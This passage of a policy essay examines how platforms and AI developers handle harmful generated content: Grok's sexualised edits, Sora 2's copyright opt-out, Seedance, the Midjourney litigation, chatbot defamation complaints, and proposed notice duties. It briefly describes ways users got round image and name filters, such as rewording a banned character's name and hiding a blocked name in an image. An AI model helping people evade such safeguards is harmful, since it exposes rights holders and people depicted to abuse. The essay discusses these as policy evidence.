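In November, X answered the two states with its fullest statement on the matter. It said that people who made such pictures had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said that it "acted promptly" to tighten protections when some of them succeeded earlier in the year, and that these protections now aim to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people. It called for the prosecution of those responsible.

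Parts of this are fair. Users did choose to make the pictures, some of them broke the law, and the restrictions did reduce the output. The claim about circumvention may also be true of some explicit images made in the app, but it doesn't describe what happened on X in January. Bouchaud found that users there asked publicly, in plain words, for bikinis and transparent clothes, and Grok complied. X took 11 days to introduce the paywall and 16 to add the filter, which is prompt compared with passing a new law but slow for a company that can change its own software in an afternoon and whose owner was joking along with users.

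### Missing safeguards or unenforced duties

Observers have drawn two lessons from this. Fedorczyk (2026), in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, argues that developers have to build safeguards in from the start rather than add them later. On this reading, the failure happened before 29 December, when xAI released a photo editor that would undress strangers on request. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules at all when it hasn't enforced the ones it has. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Marsh similarly presses the Commission on enforcement in *Sexualized images on X*, and points out that X's problem with sexual images goes well beyond Grok and that X blocked the group's research into it.

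There is a very strong case that Grok lacked feasible safeguards. When Reuters reporters compared image generators, Grok's rivals refused the same requests, so a filter was technically possible, and X itself then added one within 16 days. Vergnolle's own evidence also supports this reading, since internal documents she cites put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

The enforcement argument explains why the company felt free to launch the feature in that state. European and British law already required X to assess the risks of a major new feature before introducing it. If the Commission had objected to the first risk report that left Grok out, X might have had to consider the photo editor's risks before releasing it. This is speculation, and a company willing to ignore the risk may also have been willing to ignore the regulator. An investigation that takes more than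 ten months is also too slow to stop a flood of images that peaks in ten days.

Neither reading does much to support the case for notice-and-takedown. The unenforced duties were mostly duties to prevent harm, and they differ from upstream controls mainly in that they apply to X as a platform. On 5 January, a woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under her own picture. Faster responses to complaints would have helped her, but only after strangers had seen the picture.

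New law was still needed for some of what happened. Ofcom couldn't investigate the creation of images in the standalone app, because the Act didn't cover it. The EU ban that took effect on 2 December covers such apps but not bikini pictures, which were a large part of the surge in January. The older Digital Services Act may work better for those, because it requires X to reduce risks such as gender-based violence even when a particular picture is legal.

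## Complaints sent directly to developers

A platform that acts on a complaint removes one picture, but a developer can change what its model produces for every user. OpenAI tried a version of this in autumn 2025 by requiring owners of copyrighted characters to ask for them to be excluded, but it began to abandon the policy within days.

### Sora 2 and the retreat from opting out

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Users could generate living public figures only with their consent, but could generate copyrighted characters unless the owners opted out. According to Reuters, OpenAI first told studios and talent agencies about the opt-out the week before the release. Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* that OpenAI would not accept blanket opt-out requests covering all of a studio's work.

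Users quickly filled the app with other people's characters. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood's Uneasy Alliance With AI* describes a popular format in which SpongeBob swears at a police officer during a traffic stop and speeds away. Disney told OpenAI to exclude all its characters and added that it didn't have to opt out to keep its rights. On 6 October the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, made the same point in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), saying that preventing infringement is OpenAI's job and not the owners'.

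The studios had a good argument. A copyright notice to a website identifies a copy that already exists, whereas OpenAI's opt-out required owners to list in advance everything a user might think of, and a studio's back catalogue can contain thousands of characters.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a change of policy on 3 October. In *Sora update #1*, he promised owners "more granular control over generation of characters", similar to the opt-in rule for people, and a share of the revenue if they allowed their characters to appear. He also warned that some "edge cases" would get through, and they did. Warner Bros. Discovery found its Rick and Morty characters on the app, and TheWrap's reporter soon generated a dancing Godzilla and a chase with *Star Wars* fighters. According to NPR (2025), OpenAI later said it would block well-known characters on its public feed and take down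 existing videos that broke the new policy.

Requiring permission first didn't work perfectly for people either. Users generated the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice although he had never opted in, and he took the matter to his union. In a joint statement published by SAG-AFTRA (2025) on 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards, and promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints. Even a rule of prior permission therefore needs a complaint channel, because developers learn from complaints where their filters fail. Cranston had the support of a union and two of the largest talent agencies, which few victims of fake nudes have.

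OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. on 16 October 2025, after his estate complained about disrespectful ones. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025), the company acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but concluded that families should ultimately have control. Valinsky, in *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. Deepfakes After His Family Complained*, reports that other estates could make the same request. A pause of this kind stops a teacher's reconstruction of the March on Washington as well as the insulting videos, whereas takedown would have removed only the videos that someone had reported.

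MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) says the safeguards reduced interest in the app. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), though the novelty may simply have worn off. OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026. The closure also ended a deal for Disney to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. That deal suggests that Disney's objection was partly about who sets the terms, because a studio can sell permission only if developers need it, and under an opt-out system it can only ask them to stop.

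### Seedance 2.0 starts the argument again

The blocks on Sora did not apply to other generators. On 12 February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched Seedance 2.0, and a fake video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt soon spread widely on the Chinese internet. Disney sent ByteDance a legal letter on 13 February, accusing it of supplying the service with a pirated library of Disney characters, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Reuters' *ByteDance pledges to prevent unauthorised IP use on AI video tool* (2026) reports that ByteDance promised on 16 February to prevent unauthorised use of intellectual property.

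ByteDance's promises did not satisfy Hollywood. Four more studios wrote to complain, and on 20 February the Motion Picture Association sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, demanding "far more than general statements", according to a copy obtained by Axios (*Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*, 2026). In March, two American senators called the promises a "delay tactic" and told ByteDance to shut the model down (*Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*, Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn).

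ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association reached an agreement on 17 August, about six months after Disney's letter. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reports that it covers Seedance and the image model Seedream, which ByteDance offers through apps such as TikTok and CapCut. Both sides say newer versions have better protections, in statements reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026). Neither statement gives a failure rate for these protections, so outsiders can't tell how much the letters achieved. Neither mentions Disney's complaint that ByteDance had used its works for training.

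OpenAI and ByteDance both announced changes within four days of launch, which is quick by legal standards. But the complainants were among the world's most powerful copyright owners, and even they had to make a new complaint to each new developer, much as a victim has to report the same picture to each platform.

### Midjourney's reliance on notices

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney on 11 June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed on 4 September, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports that Midjourney, in its answer to the first suit, says it can't police tens of millions of users and relies instead on notices from copyright owners. This amounts to a defence of notice-based rules. Warner replies that other developers exclude protected works from training, reject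 infringing prompts or screen outputs, and that Midjourney does none of this in any meaningful way, according to JD Supra's *Ruh-Roh! Major Studios Charge AI Generator Midjourney With Copyright Violations*.

Midjourney's liability depends largely on who makes the copy when a user types "Elsa from *Frozen*". If Midjourney does, it is liable for direct infringement even before it receives a notice, because direct infringement doesn't require knowledge. If the user does, the studios have to show that Midjourney is responsible for what its users do, which the Supreme Court made harder in *Cox v. Sony*.

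In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on that second theory, using a strategy that had already worked for OpenAI, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026). The studios answered that their claim also covers deliberately encouraging infringement and profiting from infringement that Midjourney could control, neither of which *Cox* rules out. McKool Smith, a law firm that tracks the case, summarises both arguments. Reports published up to mid-October describe no ruling on the motion. Meanwhile, the case has moved on to evidence, and on 29 September a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to copy the training data for versions 4 to 8 into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

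The studios have done better so far against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo. On 22 May 2026, two months after *Cox*, a California judge refused to dismiss their claims of direct and secondary infringement (Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026)). The judge also held that the company has to answer in an American court (Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026)). The judge found only that the claims are plausible, and the studios still have to prove them.

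### False statements about named people

A false statement about a person is harder to identify than an infringing picture of Elsa. Elsa looks much the same in every such picture, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time and may repeat the falsehood only occasionally.

Suppose a chatbot accuses a woman of fraud in 2% of its answers about her. She complains, and an employee at the developer asks the chatbot about her 20 times. There is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that the employee never sees the accusation and closes the complaint as unfounded. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the employee would need 149 attempts. If the developer tries to fix the problem but only cuts the rate to 0.2%, it would take about 1,500 attempts to have the same chance of noticing that the problem remains. A developer can automate these checks, but having one person check complaints by hand won't be enough.

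*Walters v. OpenAI* shows little about how developers should respond to complaints, because Mark Walters never made one before he sued. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and the summary included a made-up accusation that Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist didn't believe it and published nothing. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault, and he had lost nothing. Georgia law also barred punitive damages because he had not requested a correction.

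Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained to Meta before suing it in 2025. His suit said he told the company in August 2024 that its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. By his account, Meta then stopped the chatbot from writing about him, but its voice version later repeated the accusation. A Meta executive apologised publicly and admitted that the fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. They settled in August 2025, before any court decided whether blocking his name had been enough. Starbuck sued Google that October over different falsehoods, which he says continued after he complained.

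A Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, may have a stronger claim for damages than Walters did. It sued Google in 2025, saying customers had cancelled contracts after an AI search summary included the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

In Europe, people can use data-protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate even if nobody else has read it. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained in 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information when prompted with his name but couldn't correct the date alone. In 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons, in a story that included his real home town. Newer versions of ChatGPT searched the web and stopped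 repeating the story, but noyb argued that this didn't prove the false data was no longer in the model. Any false data that remained would matter mainly if somebody used the model without web search.

A complaint accomplishes even less when the model is open-weight. In autumn 2025 Senator Blackburn told Google that its Gemma model had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google withdrew Gemma from its AI Studio website, but it couldn't change the copies people had already downloaded.

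### What a developer can change

| Response to a complaint | What it misses | What it blocks or damages by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Block a name in prompts or answers | Descriptions, misspellings, other products | Everyone else with the name, and true information |
| Filter outputs for a character or a claim | New drawing styles, rewording | Parody, and reports that the claim is false |
| Supply correct facts through search or instructions | Answers given without them | Little, unless the source is wrong |
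| Retrain without the material | Months of use before the new model is ready, and things the model can still piece together | Lawful uses of the same material |
| Remove the knowledge from the finished model | Abilities that return with further training | Related subjects |

Blocking a name is the quickest and crudest response to a complaint. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and removed the block. ChatGPT also would not write the names of several people it was known to have defamed, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had described as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had exposed. Such blocks can also be abused. One researcher found that printing "David Mayer" faintly in an image could make ChatGPT stop processing the image.

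Blocking a name also blocks answers about everyone else who has it, so more is lost when the name is common. Suppose 1,000 people are named Maria Jensen, and a chatbot receives 20,000 questions a month that mention the name. One Maria Jensen is the subject of 400 of those questions, and the chatbot falsely accuses her of fraud in 5% of its answers to them, or 20 times a month. Blocking the name prevents those 20 answers and 19,980 others, including every answer about a Maria Jensen who is a surgeon or a novelist.

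A narrower filter could block only answers that combine the name with an accusation of fraud. If it caught 18 of the 20 false answers and wrongly stopped 60 others, perhaps about a different Maria Jensen who prosecutes fraud, it would do far less damage than blocking the name completely. But two people a month would still read that the complainant is a criminal, and one of them might be about to hire her. For a name as rare as Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a complete block would affect almost no one else, though it would still hide true information about him.

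For characters, checking the finished picture usually works better than checking the prompt for a name. A user can get round a ban on "SpongeBob" by asking for a square yellow sponge in brown trousers, but the result still looks like SpongeBob. However, checking the picture can also block lawful parodies, because they look like him too. Retraining is hard to justify for a single error, such as a wrong birth date, but it makes sense when many complaints concern the same material and the developer is about to train a new model anyway.

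### A notice duty or a safe harbour

Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer proposed in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that the EU extend the notice procedure in its Digital Services Act to developers. People could report harmful outputs, and developers would give priority to reports from trusted flaggers, organisations approved for their expertise. This would close a gap in the Act, which was written for services that host or spread users' content. An answer in a private chat may never be posted on such a service.

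The American law professor Eugene Volokh reached a similar result through libel law in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). A company doesn't know in advance which falsehoods its model will write. But Volokh argued that if someone points out a specific one and the company doesn't try to block it, that could amount to the recklessness that public figures have to prove in a libel case.

Peter Henderson and co-authors, in *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), suggested that the law could offer safe harbours to developers that use strong technical measures against copying. Unlike a direct copy of Section 512, this would require developers to earn protection by preventing harm, not just by answering complaints. This is better than a safe harbour for answering complaints alone, which would have let OpenAI launch Sora 2 with every famous character available and owe nothing until the owners complained.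 But it is hard to decide which measures are strong enough, and a small developer may not be able to afford them.

Under a notice duty, a developer's block on a name would also be harder to contest than a platform's removal of a video, because there is no uploader to object. The people who lose out are future users, who see a refusal and don't know that a complaint caused it. A politician could get a true story about a conviction blocked, and no one would receive a notice to contest. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing the blocks they impose, letting outsiders challenge them, and retesting each one when a new model comes out. They would have to protect complainants' privacy, since a public list of people falsely accused of crimes would repeat the harm.

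The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a modest complaint channel. Developers that sign its copyright chapter name a contact point and accept detailed electronic complaints from copyright owners. They promise to handle these diligently and within a reasonable time, but may ignore plainly unfounded or repeated ones. A complaint has to allege that the developer broke the chapter's commitments. One of those is to use proportionate safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material, so a near-copy of an illustration could support a complaint. The chapter sets no fixed deadline and doesn't require the developer to block a particular output. Signing is also voluntary. OpenAI and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

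### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act is a bill in the US Congress that would give people a national right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, and it was still pending that October, when OpenAI and Cranston's representatives endorsed it in their joint statement. The right could pass to heirs and last up to 70 years after death.

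The 2025 bill relies mostly on notices to platforms. A platform would have to remove a replica after a valid notice and use digital fingerprints to find and remove matching copies. Companies that make tools would be liable mainly if they designed or marketed a tool for producing unauthorised replicas. A general video generator such as Sora 2 probably wouldn't fit that description, so OpenAI may have given up little by supporting the bill.

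The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the bill, arguing that fingerprint filters will remove lawful speech, that liability for tools will discourage useful ones, and that a procedure for identifying anonymous users will help people unmask their critics. The bill exempts news, satire and parody, but fingerprint filters, like copyright filters, have trouble recognising these. Supporters can reply that state laws on likeness vary widely and that a performer shouldn't have to negotiate with each new developer. That is a good argument for a national right, but the bill's fingerprints, like hash matching, would miss each new fake from a general-purpose generator.
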